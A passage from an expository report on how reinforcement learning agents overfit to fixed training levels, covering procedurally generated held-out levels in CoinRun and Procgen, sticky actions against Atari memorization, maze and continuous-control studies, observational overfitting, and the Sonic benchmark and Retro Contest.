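# Overfitting to fixed training levels in reinforcement learning, and testing on procedurally generated held-out levels

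## Levels, seeds and the separation of training from testing

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. It overfits when it does well on the game levels, mazes or simulated rooms it trained on but badly on new ones of the same kind. For a long time researchers had no routine way to notice this, because they trained and tested programs on the same levels. Around 2018, several groups began to generate levels by algorithm, train programs on some of them and test on others.

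### A platform game and its vocabulary

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game simple enough to illustrate most of the terms. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them, some of which move, kill the character on contact.

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. At each time step it receives an observation and picks an action, such as a jump or a step to the right. In CoinRun the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and in this line of research it is a neural network. After each action, the game returns the next observation and a numerical *reward*. CoinRun gives a fixed positive reward for reaching the coin and nothing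 for anything else. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

The *return* is the total reward of an episode. During training, most algorithms use a discounted version, in which a reward *k* steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1 (see Murphy's 2025 overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*). With the CoinRun paper's $\gamma$ of 0.999, a coin 500 steps away counts for about 61% of its value, so the agent has some incentive to reach it quickly. Published scores usually leave out the discount. If the coin is worth 100 points, an episode returns either 0 or 100, and the mean return over many episodes is the percentage in which the agent gets the coin.

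Most studies of overfitting to levels train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates whether each action led to more or less return than expected, and adjusts the network to make the better actions more probable. It also removes the incentive for large changes in a single update, so that one lucky batch cannot easily undo what the policy has learnt.

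### Why agents took their test in the training environment

Supervised learning trains a program on labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them, and tests it on examples it has not seen. A program that stored every training photograph with its label would score perfectly on those photographs but could not label any others. Only a test on new photographs can distinguish it from a program that has learnt what a dog looks like.

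Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the standard test bed of reinforcement learning, in which a program can play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. They wrote that training and evaluating on the same data is poor practice and can grossly overestimate performance, and to prevent this they proposed splitting the games into two sets. They used five games to tune the learning algorithm's settings and the way it encoded the screen, then ran the finished method on fifty others. In each of those fifty, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 evaluation episodes of the same game without further learning.

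Tuning a method on five games and testing it on unseen ones guards against settings that suit only those five. This problem showed up in DISCO, a method that tries to detect objects on the screen, which did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the unseen ones. The split does not guard against an agent memorising one game's particular sequence of events.

There was also a respectable reason for testing an agent where it trained. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a review of five years of practice, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) described a traditional aim of the field as an agent that keeps improving as it gathers experience. If that is the aim, it is natural to report the score an agent earns while it learns, and they recommended reporting the average over the last episodes of training, with no separate evaluation phase. In keeping with this practice,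 "generalization" referred to unfamiliar states inside one environment, such as an arrangement of enemies that the agent had not met before.

Testing on separate levels was also difficult in practice. Each Atari game in the original software began in the same state, and the same joystick movements always led to the same outcome, so there was no obvious supply of other levels to hold back. An agent could in principle score well by replaying a memorized series of movements without looking at the screen. The paper that introduced CoinRun still described testing on the training levels as customary. OpenAI's announcement, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, compared this to testing on the training set in supervised learning.

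### How a seed becomes a level

Holding levels back for testing requires a large supply of them. Procedural generation, which makes levels by algorithm instead of by hand, provides this with very little effort. It relies on a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that starts from one whole number, the *seed*, and computes a long sequence of numbers that looks random but is always the same for the same seed. The *level generator*, the program that builds the level, uses these numbers in sequence to make its choices.

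CoinRun's generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences the number of sections in the level, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles occur. CoinRun later became the first member of Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) published in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. In Procgen, the generator also picks the artwork and sets where and when moving objects appear. A hypothetical seed 7 might produce difficulty 2, five sections, a desert background and a moving monster in the fourth section. Entering the same seed again produces the same level on any machine with the same version of the game.

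The seed can even determine events during play that look random. In Chaser, one of the Procgen games, the enemies make pseudorandom decisions that depend on the level seed.

Seed 8 starts a different sequence and may well give a level that has nothing in common with the one from seed 7. Seeds are only labels, so two seeds that are close as numbers need not give similar levels. This makes the split between training and testing very easy to carry out but rather hard to refine. The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, describes the two Procgen settings that control this split, one for the lowest seed and one for the number of distinct levels. Setting them to 0 and 500 confines the agent to seeds 0 to 499 and leaves every other seed free for testing. The settings offer no way to request, say, the same level with one more monster.

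"Seed" also refers to a different number, which sets the network's starting weights and the random sampling during training. Researchers vary it to see whether a result holds up when they train again from scratch. This report calls it the *run seed*.

### The contextual Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a single environment. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. One CoinRun level is one such process. For a whole collection of levels, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a *contextual* Markov decision process, a family of decision problems with an index *c*, the context:

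$$\mathcal{M} = \bigl(S',\, A,\, O,\, R,\, T,\, C,\, \phi,\, p(s' \mid c),\, p(c)\bigr)$$

In the platform game, $S'$ is the set of game states (the positions and movements of the character and monsters), $A$ is the set of actions, and $O$ is the set of images the agent can receive. $R$ gives the reward and $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. $C$ is the set of contexts, which here are the seeds. $\phi$ maps a state and a context to an image. $p(s' \mid c)$ is the distribution of starting states in level $c$, and $p(c)$ is the probability of each seed.

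The definition is more than a relabelling because $T$ gives probability zero to any change of context within an episode, so the level can change only between episodes. The agent in CoinRun sees the image but not the seed, so it can identify the level only from what the image shows. If $C$ has a single member, the family reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, and the older Atari practice is an example of this special case.

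Now write $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level *c*, and let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the training seeds. The expected training return is the average over those seeds, and the expected held-out return is the average over everything the generator can make:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, c_i) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \sum_{c \in C} p(c)\, J(\pi, c)$$

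The *generalization gap* is the first minus the second:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

Strictly, the second average includes the training seeds, and Procgen's protocol does use the full distribution for testing. This hardly matters, because 500 training seeds are only about one in 8.6 million of CoinRun's $2^{32}$ possible seeds. Nobody can run every seed, so researchers estimate the average from a sample. For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues averaged 10,000 episodes for each figure. With each coin worth 100 points, the sampling error in one trained agent's held-out return is at most half a point. They test agents *zero-shot*, meaning without any further learning on the new levels.

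The training seeds are drawn at random from the same generator, so for a policy fixed before the draw, the two averages would differ only by chance. This no longer holds after training, because the algorithm selects the policy for its success on $c_1, \dots, c_n$ in particular. Training reinforces anything that helps on those levels, including features that no other level shares. If seed 7 is the only training level with a desert background, the rule "jump when the tall cactus reaches the middle of the screen" may work as well there as learning to watch the monster. Good performance that depends on such peculiarities of the training levels is called *memorization*.

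### Three tests that go by one name

Papers use "generalization" for at least three different tests, and a good result in one says little about the next.

An agent can face a new situation in a level it knows. Machado and colleagues describe two ways Atari researchers have arranged this. One is to begin the evaluation with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, so that the enemies have moved by the time it takes over. The other is to start from a position sampled from a human's game. Either way, the agent needs more than one fixed series of movements, but the game is otherwise the same, and methods that exploit its predictability still perform well. In some games, such as Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. The CoinRun equivalent would be to start the character halfway through level 7, with the desert and the monster in their usual places.

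Testing on held-out seeds instead requires the agent to play new levels from the same generator. The layout, artwork and enemies may all be new in detail, but the kinds of thing that can occur, and their frequencies, are the same as in training. The gap formula describes this test, which is still in ordinary use. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), for example, trained each of its CoinRun agents on 20 levels and tested it on 500 unseen ones. With a generator that takes only a seed, the experimenter can vary only the number of training seeds, and this choice matters a good deal. Kirk and colleagues point out that if the agent trains on nearly all the seeds, testing on the few that remain checks little more than whether it has memorized its training levels.

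Finally, the test levels can come from a different distribution than the training levels, which is called *distribution shift*. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on harder ones. Changing the proportions of levels the generator already makes is enough to cause a shift. For example, a hypothetical agent might get the coin in 95% of easy levels, 80% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones, whether or not it has trained on them. It would score 75% on the usual even mixture and 50% on hard levels alone, a "gap" of 25 points even though it has memorized nothing. A larger shift changes the rules for building levels. CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so held-out seeds cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right. If the coin moved, the agent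 that runs right would keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralization*.

### Reading the gap beside the held-out return

Even within the held-out-seed test, the gap is easy to misread, because a smaller gap doesn't always mean better performance on new levels. Two more invented agents illustrate this. The first gets the coin on 60% of the training levels and 60% of the held-out levels, a gap of 0. The second gets it on 99% of the training levels and 90% of the held-out levels, a gap of 9 points. The second agent is the better choice for finishing a new level, despite its larger gap, because it succeeds on more of the held-out levels.

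An agent that ignores the screen and presses buttons at random cannot overfit, so the gap between its training and test scores is about zero. Cobbe and colleagues noted a less extreme case in the Procgen paper, where some games show a relatively small gap only because the agents did poorly on both training and test levels.

Kirk and colleagues argue that the agent with the smaller gap is sometimes preferable. They reason that benchmark games are far from the tasks people eventually care about, and that an agent whose performance drops less between training and testing gives better assurance that it will behave in a new setting roughly as it did in the old one. This is a reason to report the gap, and perhaps to use it to choose between two agents with similar held-out returns. It does not justify preferring the agent that scores 60, and Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as an addition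 to test performance, never as a replacement.

Both figures also need a baseline, which is the return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random on the same levels. This *random floor* can be well above zero. In the Atari game Asterix, Bellemare and colleagues recorded 288 points for random play, against 987 for their best learning agent. If random play in some platform game already reached the coin in 55% of the levels, an agent with a held-out return of 60 would have learnt very little, even if the gap between its training and held-out returns were small.

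## Experiments that expose memorization directly

An agent called Brute played Atari games without interpreting the screen. It searched for a sequence of joystick movements that scored well and then repeated it. Machado and colleagues recount that in an early evaluation, Brute outscored the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games. Some of them had designed Brute to exploit the games' determinism.

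### Brute and sticky actions

Brute keeps a tree of everything it has tried. Each node represents one complete history, meaning all the actions and screens since the episode began, and stores the result and reward of each action tried next. One trial of an action is enough, because the same action after the same history always has the same result. Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest return. It plays that sequence in the next episode with an occasional random action, and if the deviation leads to a higher score, the new sequence replaces the old one. Brute uses the screens only to tell histories apart. In a deterministic game the actions already determine the screens, so each branch is in effect a list of joystick movements.

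Atari programmers built pseudorandom events into some games. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that the generator's starting number had to be fixed in the cartridge, so the programmers made the generator advance by one step per frame, even during the title screen. A human player's delay in pressing start supplied the randomness. A program that always starts on the same frame gets the same "random" events each time.

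Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* as a remedy. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at time step *t*, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" sets the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25, so the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. This makes no difference while the agent holds the same action, but a script that changes action 20 times runs unaltered with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. After the first unwanted repeat, the character is in a different position and the rest of the script no longer fits. Brute treats every history as unrelated to every other, so it can't use what it learned in similar situations.

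An agent that chooses its action from the current screen can correct the slip at the next step. Machado and colleagues compared Brute with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), a method that trains a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action from the screen. These are their mean scores after 50 million frames of training:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
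|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Brute outscored DQN in only two of these five games. That is a weaker result than the earlier 45 out of 55, although the earlier count came from a different evaluation protocol. The effect of sticky actions is clearer. In Asterix, they cut Brute's score by about 96% and DQN's by about 11%.

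In an earlier experiment, Hausknecht and Stone compared two sets of neural networks evolved to play Atari games, one in fully deterministic games and the other with 0.5% random actions. They tested both sets on 61 games under three kinds of added randomness. A delay of up to 499 idle steps at the start disrupted both sets. Random actions severely disrupted the memorizing networks, which had evolved in deterministic games, even at a rate of 0.5%. Randomly repeating the last action hurt those networks just as much but had very little effect on the others, which is the result a test for memorized sequences should give.

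Random idle steps at the start also protect less well against scripts than sticky actions do, because an agent needs at most 31 scripts if an episode can begin with 0 to 30 idle steps. This difference figured in a 2018 dispute over Go-Explore, a method that returns to promising game states and explores onward from them. Irpan (2018) objected in *go explore* that the reported results depended on resetting the game or replaying memorized actions, and that the scores came from games with only random idle starts, whereas the best earlier scores came from games that also used sticky actions.

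### Mazes with levels held back

Sticky actions expose an agent that repeats a fixed sequence of actions. A neural network can also memorize by recognising the level from the image and recalling what worked there. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this in small grid mazes, where they could generate any number of levels from seeds.

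Each maze contains five kinds of object. Two add 1 point each, two subtract 1 point each, and the fifth, a key, adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point if it fails to take the key within 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return in every maze is therefore 2.1, which the agent earns by collecting both good objects and then the key. The simplest version is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. Another has 13 by 13 cells with eight scattered obstacles, and the hardest has internal walls that form tunnels. The agent sees the whole maze as a stack of simple images that show the walls, each object and the agent's position.

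The training algorithm, A3C, runs several workers in parallel, which send their updates to one shared network. Zhang and colleagues added a test worker that repeatedly fetches the latest network and plays held-out levels with it, but never sends updates back. This gives a held-out score throughout training, much like the validation curve in supervised learning.

"A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compared agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 maze levels. In all three kinds of maze, the best agents reached the maximum return on their training levels however many they trained on, so training return did not predict performance on held-out levels. In the empty room, agents with convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) scored 2.1 on their 10 training levels and -0.1 on held-out ones. With 10,000 training levels, they scored 2.1 on both. The harder mazes required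 more training levels, and in the tunnels, agents trained on 1,000 levels still scored lower on held-out levels than on training levels. Some agents with few training levels also got worse on held-out levels as training went on, while their training return stayed high.

For each setting, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 training jobs with varying network designs and reported the average of the three with the highest training returns. This selection suits a study of overfitting, since an agent that never learnt its training levels can't overfit to them, but the averages don't represent a typical run.

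### Random rewards as a test of memory

The gap with 10 levels could have arisen without memorization if the agents had learnt a general but incomplete skill that happened to be enough for those 10 mazes. To find out how much the networks could memorize, Zhang and colleagues changed the training levels so that no general skill would tell an agent which objects to take.

Zhang and colleagues generated each maze as before, then independently flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*, so an object worth 1 point could become worth −1. The level's seed determined the flips, so an agent that returned to the same maze found the same good and bad objects. They redrew the flips if every object's reward was negative, and rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1. They left the held-out levels unchanged.

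At *p* = 0.5, an object's appearance carries no information about its value, and a red diamond is as likely to be bad as good. The agent can learn an object's value by taking it, but by then it has gained or lost the points. To choose well beforehand, it must recognise the maze and remember which objects were good in it, so a high training return can only come from memorization. The design also guarantees a poor return on held-out mazes, so that result adds little evidence.

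The table gives the returns in the empty room. In each pair, the first number is for convolutional networks and the second is for fully connected networks, which have a separate connection for every cell of the image.

| Training levels | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, held-out | Random signs (*p* = 0.5), training | Random signs (*p* = 0.5), held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / 2.1 | -0.1 / -0.6 | 2.1 / 2.1 | -0.6 / -0.4 |
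| 100 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.2 / 0.9 | 2.1 / 2.0 | -0.6 / -0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.0 / 1.6 | 2.0 / 2.0 | -0.1 / -0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 1.9 | 1.2 / 1.3 | -0.1 / -0.1 |

Both kinds of network learnt the arbitrary signs for 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. With 10,000 mazes, they started to run out of capacity but still earned more than half of the maximum reward.

At smaller values of *p*, agents can still learn a general rule, because most red diamonds are good. At *p* = 0.2 with 10,000 levels, the convolutional agents scored 1.6 in training and 1.5 on held-out levels. When there were too many exceptions to memorize, they learned a policy that mostly followed the rule.

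Convolutional and fully connected networks memorized about equally well, but the convolutional ones did better on normal held-out levels at every number of training levels. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so what it learns about a diamond in one corner carries over to a diamond in another. This suits a game in which an object's value doesn't depend on its position. A fully connected network has to learn an object's value separately for each cell. Zhang and colleagues then tried larger convolutional networks, which memorized more than either of the earlier kinds, scoring 1.6 on 10,000 mazes with random signs. They still scored 2.1 on normal held-out levels after training on 10,000 normal levels.

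The random-sign scores show how much a network can memorize when only memorization is rewarded, not how much ordinary agents memorize. The convolutional networks that could memorize 1,000 arbitrary mazes scored 2.0 on new mazes after training on 1,000 normal ones, so whatever they memorized in normal training barely lowered their score. The test rules out the idea that networks in reinforcement learning are too small, or see too many different game states, to memorize their levels.

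### Why added randomness missed the overfitting

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the safeguards used in Atari would have detected memorization. They tested agents trained without these safeguards on their own training levels, adding sticky actions, random starting positions, or both. In the empty room, scores stayed high even for agents that did badly on held-out levels. When they varied the stickiness from 0 to 1, the curves for agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 were nearly identical, although only the agents trained on 10,000 levels solved new mazes.

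A few recorded episodes help explain this, though Zhang and colleagues picked them by hand as typical cases, so they are illustrations rather than further evidence. One agent had trained on only 10 tunnel mazes. In a new maze, it took one nearby object and then wandered in the same corner until time ran out. In a training maze, it collected everything worth having in about 30 steps, or about 45 with a stickiness of 0.25. A repeated action moves the agent only a cell or so off its route. The agent had probably been in that cell before, because its policy is partly random and had often strayed from the best route during training. Zhang and colleagues call what it had learnt a "soft" lookup table, which still works when the agent is slightly out of place.

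The same agent succeeded even with a stickiness of 0.99. Under the formula above, the game then almost always executes the action the agent chose one step earlier, and an action that suited the last cell usually suits the next one too. In a harsher version, the game repeats the action it last *executed*, so at a stickiness of 0.99 the agent stands still for nearly the whole episode. That version lowered the scores of all agents alike, whether they generalized or not.

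Starting the agent in a distant part of the maze was a larger disturbance, and in this example it did expose the memorization, because the agent got stuck in a corner of a maze it otherwise solved perfectly. But random starts test only navigation, so they did not expose the memorization in another agent, which had trained on 1,000 mazes with random signs. That agent had learnt to navigate in general but had memorized the rewards, so from any starting point it found its way to the objects that were good in that particular maze.

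Random starts and sticky actions were a little better at preventing overfitting than at detecting it. Agents trained with random starts had slightly higher held-out returns, and the results with sticky actions looked similar. In the empty room, the agents could still fit random signs almost perfectly. Combining the two techniques made it harder to memorize large numbers of random mazes in the version with obstacles, but made no significant difference to training scores in the tunnels. These results may not hold for other games, and in CoinRun adding randomness during training did help. To detect overfitting, Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test levels even when the environment is already noisy, since random starts and sticky actions don't change the maze the agent has memorized. The Procgen paper later gave a similar warning about agents that train on one fixed sequence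 of levels.

### Continuous control

The mazes have a finite number of cells and five possible moves. But many reinforcement learning problems, especially in robotics, involve positions and speeds that vary continuously, so an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) studied such tasks concurrently in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, a seed sets only the starting state, including the target's position if the task has a target. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others.

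Agents overfit, but training on a handful of seeds was often enough to prevent it. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the gap between training and held-out performance largely disappeared at around 10 training seeds. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents given images clearly overfit, but agents given four numbers for position and speed did not. In Thrower, where a simulated arm throws a ball into a box, mean held-out return was about -101 with one training seed, -75 with two, -53 with five and -50 with 100. In a version with five boxes, only one of which counted, there was still a gap at 100 seeds.

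The number of seeds an agent needs evidently depends on how much the environment varies between them. To approach real-world variety, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau built a task from photographs and handwritten digits. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden image, uncovers a small window with each move, and earns a point when it classifies the image correctly. For the digits, a gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 10,000 images, and it was larger than for a classifier that saw each image whole. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because one image can appear in many partly uncovered forms.

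They also devised a random-reward test for continuous tasks, which divides the states into three equal bins, for example by the angle of the pole. With a given probability, the test multiplies the reward in each bin by a random number between -1 and 1 that is fixed for each seed. Agents trained on one seed learnt the random rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds could not, and instead learnt the true reward as long as enough of it remained.

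Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute this to a lack of capacity. That may be right, but there is another possible explanation for the contrast with the 1,000 memorized mazes. The maze is visible in every image, so the agent can always tell which level it is in. In Cartpole, different seeds soon lead to almost the same positions and speeds, and the four numbers the agent observes don't reveal the seed. If the same state earns a reward under one seed and a penalty under another, no network of any size can fit both. Cartpole is also a poor choice for this test, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The normal game gives 1 point for every step the pole stays up, so an agent that learns to prolong the episode to collect some random positive reward also does well at the original task.

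Their noise experiments give another reason not to replace held-out levels with disturbances, since a noisy test would have understated the difference between agents. Without noise, Thrower agents with 100 training seeds beat those with one seed by about 49 points on the test seeds. With random noise of variance 0.2 in the observations, the difference shrank to about 21 points, mainly because the better agents lost more.

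In these experiments, agents that also learned to predict the effects of their actions overfit more when there were few training seeds. A gap between training and test performance appeared in Reacher, an arm-control task that had shown none before, and the gap in Thrower grew. Some researchers had claimed that learning to predict these effects makes agents more robust.

### Irrelevant features that happen to predict progress

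A new maze differs from an old one in both layout and appearance, so either could cause a low held-out score. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) separated the two by keeping the task the same and changing only what the agent sees. They call it *observational overfitting* when an agent relies on image features that are irrelevant to how the game works.

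In their construction, the agent never sees the true state *s* directly. In the level with seed $\theta$, it receives

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\bigl(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\bigr)$$

The function *f* is the same in every level and represents what matters, such as the character and the monsters. The function $g_\theta$ differs between levels and represents backgrounds and textures. *h* places the two outputs side by side. Both outputs depend on the state, so the agent can use either one to choose actions within a single level, but only the output of *f* helps in a new level. Since movement and rewards are identical in every level, any generalization gap must come from reliance on $g_\theta$.

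A simple control problem shows why training doesn't sort this out on its own. Suppose that the best action is a linear function of the state, $a = Ps$, and that the two halves of the observation are $W_c s$ and $W_\theta s$, where multiplying by the transposed matrix recovers *s*. Then for any number $\alpha$, the policy

$$a = \alpha\, P W_c^{\top}(W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^{\top}(W_\theta s) = Ps$$

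is perfect on the training level. In a new level with a different matrix $W_{\theta'}$, the second term no longer recovers *s*, and only $\alpha = 1$ still gives the right action. The training reward is the same for every $\alpha$, so it gives the algorithm no reason to prefer that value. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, cannot remove the unwanted part that is there from the random starting weights. In simulations, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs.

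They then hid the useful half and showed the agents only $g_\theta(s)$. This plays the same role as the random signs in the mazes, because no policy can decode every level's scrambling at once. They compared three convolutional networks from CoinRun. NatureCNN, the smallest and the worst at generalizing in CoinRun, could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5. IMPALA-LARGE, the biggest and the best at generalizing, couldn't memorize even 2.

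In the maze study, larger convolutional networks had memorized more, so size alone doesn't determine how much a network memorizes. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the IMPALA networks, whose shortcut connections between layers seem to steer training towards simpler solutions. That is plausible, though a network that can't fit two levels may just be hard to train on this kind of input. A comparison on 100 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin was worth 10 points, fits the view that design matters. Thirteen networks, most of them taken from image classification, all scored 10.0 on the training levels but between 3.0 and 6.5 on new ones.

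Song and colleagues also studied agents playing an unmodified game, *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the agent's choices highlighted the clouds, the textures and the timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still learn to earn 5,000 points on the 47 training levels. It had little more information than Brute did, but in a game that always responds in the same way, an agent can look up its next move from the elapsed time alone.

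The agent in that experiment had only the scoreboard to use. To estimate how much a normal agent depends on it, the scoreboard was covered with a black rectangle during training. Mean scores on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore did some harm to normal agents, but covering it improved their scores by only about a tenth.

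## Splitting existing games: Sonic levels and Atari game modes

The 47 training levels in that experiment came from the benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), which uses levels from three commercial *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. The benchmark needed no level generator because the games already contained dozens of levels that professional designers had made for human players. Another group did something similar with the built-in variants of Atari games.

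### The Sonic benchmark

A Sonic game consists of zones, each with its own textures and objects. Most zones have two or three acts, which share the zone's textures and objects but differ in layout. Each act counts as one level, and Nichol and colleagues used 58 levels. For the test set, they randomly picked 11 zones with more than one act and held back one random act from each. For example, Act 2 of Green Hill Zone is a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. On a test level, an agent therefore meets mostly objects it has seen in training, arranged in a new layout.

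The agent earns points for moving right, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000, plus a speed bonus of up to 1,000. Simply running right doesn't work in every level. In one Labyrinth Zone level, the player has to turn back, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past the point where the score first peaked. The benchmark also includes a form of sticky actions, which delays each action by one frame with probability 0.25.

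The agent may play and learn on each test level for one million time steps, or about 18 hours of game time, so the test is not zero-shot. It can't carry anything over from one test level to the next. Its score is the mean return over all episodes in that period, including the early ones, when it plays poorly. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than zero-shot play but too short for an agent to do well without prior experience.

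They tried two learning algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Each algorithm either started from scratch on every test level or first trained one network on all 47 training levels. These are the mean scores on the 11 test levels:

| Player | Earlier practice on training levels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 1,489 ± 43 |
| PPO | yes | 3,128 ± 117 |
| Rainbow | none | 2,749 ± 102 |
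| Rainbow | yes | 2,969 ± 170 |
| JERK (ignores the screen) | none | 1,904 ± 22 |
| Humans | two hours | 7,438 ± 624 |

Prior training doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned did transfer. Rainbow gained only about 220 points, not much more than the variation between runs. The best agent with prior training beat the best one without it by 379 points, which Nichol and colleagues concede is a small difference.

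The average lead of PPO with prior training over Rainbow from scratch also depends heavily on a single level. On Green Hill Zone Act 2, PPO scored 8,769, which was 2,437 more than Rainbow and above the human average of 8,166. Without that level, PPO's average lead would shrink from 379 points to 173. PPO did worse than Rainbow on five of the 11 levels.

The four human players had two hours of practice on the training levels and one hour on each test level. PPO had already trained for hundreds of millions of time steps, and each hundred million is about 77 days of play. The players presumably already knew what spikes and springs do in a game, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well they transferred what they learnt in those two hours.

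### Transfer and fast learning in one score

JERK, the method that ignores the screen, is related to Brute. It runs right with occasional jumps, backs up when it stops making progress, and replays its best action sequences more and more often. Because of the random delays, it keeps an average score for each sequence instead of relying on a single success. JERK beat PPO trained from scratch, and on three of the 11 test levels it beat all four learning agents in the table, including the two with prior training.

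JERK never sees the training levels, so it has nothing to transfer. It does well because a million time steps are enough to find and memorize a decent route through a test level. An agent can therefore still memorize a held-out level once the test begins. Nichol and colleagues list this among the possible flaws of their benchmark, noting that mastering a Sonic level takes some memorization.

Averaging over the whole test period also makes it unclear how much of a score comes from earlier training and how much from fast learning during the test. An agent that scores 4,000 from its first episode and never improves has about the same average as one that starts at 0 and climbs steadily to 8,000.

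Nichol and colleagues partly separated PPO's immediate performance on new levels from its ability to learn them by testing it at various points during its prior training. Its zero-shot score on the test levels hardly rose after the first few million time steps. Its score after a million steps of learning on each test level kept improving until about 50 million steps of prior training, then stopped, even though its performance on the training levels was still rising. Between those points, prior training evidently made the network a better starting point for learning without making it much better at playing a new level straight away.

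OpenAI's later announcement, *The generalization challenge*, described the Sonic agents as great on the training levels but poor on the test levels without further learning. However, the PPO agent did well on only some of the training levels, averaging 5,084 overall but scoring more than 9,000 on nine levels and less than 2,000 on nine others. Song and colleagues' agents also did far worse on unseen levels, but those tests started from various positions within the levels, so part of the drop may only reflect a shorter distance left to run.

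### The Retro Contest

OpenAI also opened the problem to outsiders through its *Retro Contest* (2018). Entrants could train on any data they liked, and their algorithms then had a million time steps on each of a set of new Sonic levels. Over two months, 229 teams submitted an average of about 20 entries each.

So many submissions created a risk that entrants would overfit to the five levels behind the public leaderboard, since they saw a score and a video after each attempt and could adjust their methods. For the final ranking, OpenAI therefore tested the top ten entrants on 11 different levels that experienced level designers had built for the contest. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* results (2018), the ranking changed only a little, so the leading teams had probably not tuned their methods very closely to the leaderboard levels.

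The winning team scored 4,692 out of 10,000, against 4,070 for OpenAI's PPO agent with prior training. The winners used a variant of that method, with colour images, more button combinations and an extra reward for reaching new screens. The second-place team scored 4,446 with a tuned version of Rainbow that learnt every level from scratch, having found that prior training made performance worse. The third-place entrant scored 4,430 using prior training, with added levels from Sonic games for other consoles.

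The contest was meant to test learning from previous experience, but the second-place agent had none. Its learning curve started well below those of the other two agents, and it made up the difference within the test period. OpenAI correctly concluded that careful tuning of an algorithm's settings matters a great deal, which also means that the ranking doesn't show which method generalizes best.

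### Atari game modes

The Atari 2600 had switches for selecting a game's variant and difficulty, and many cartridges included a series of variants. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used these settings to test generalization. They trained DQN agents on the default versions of Freeway, Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders, then tested them on other versions of the same game. They used 13 versions in total, including the defaults.

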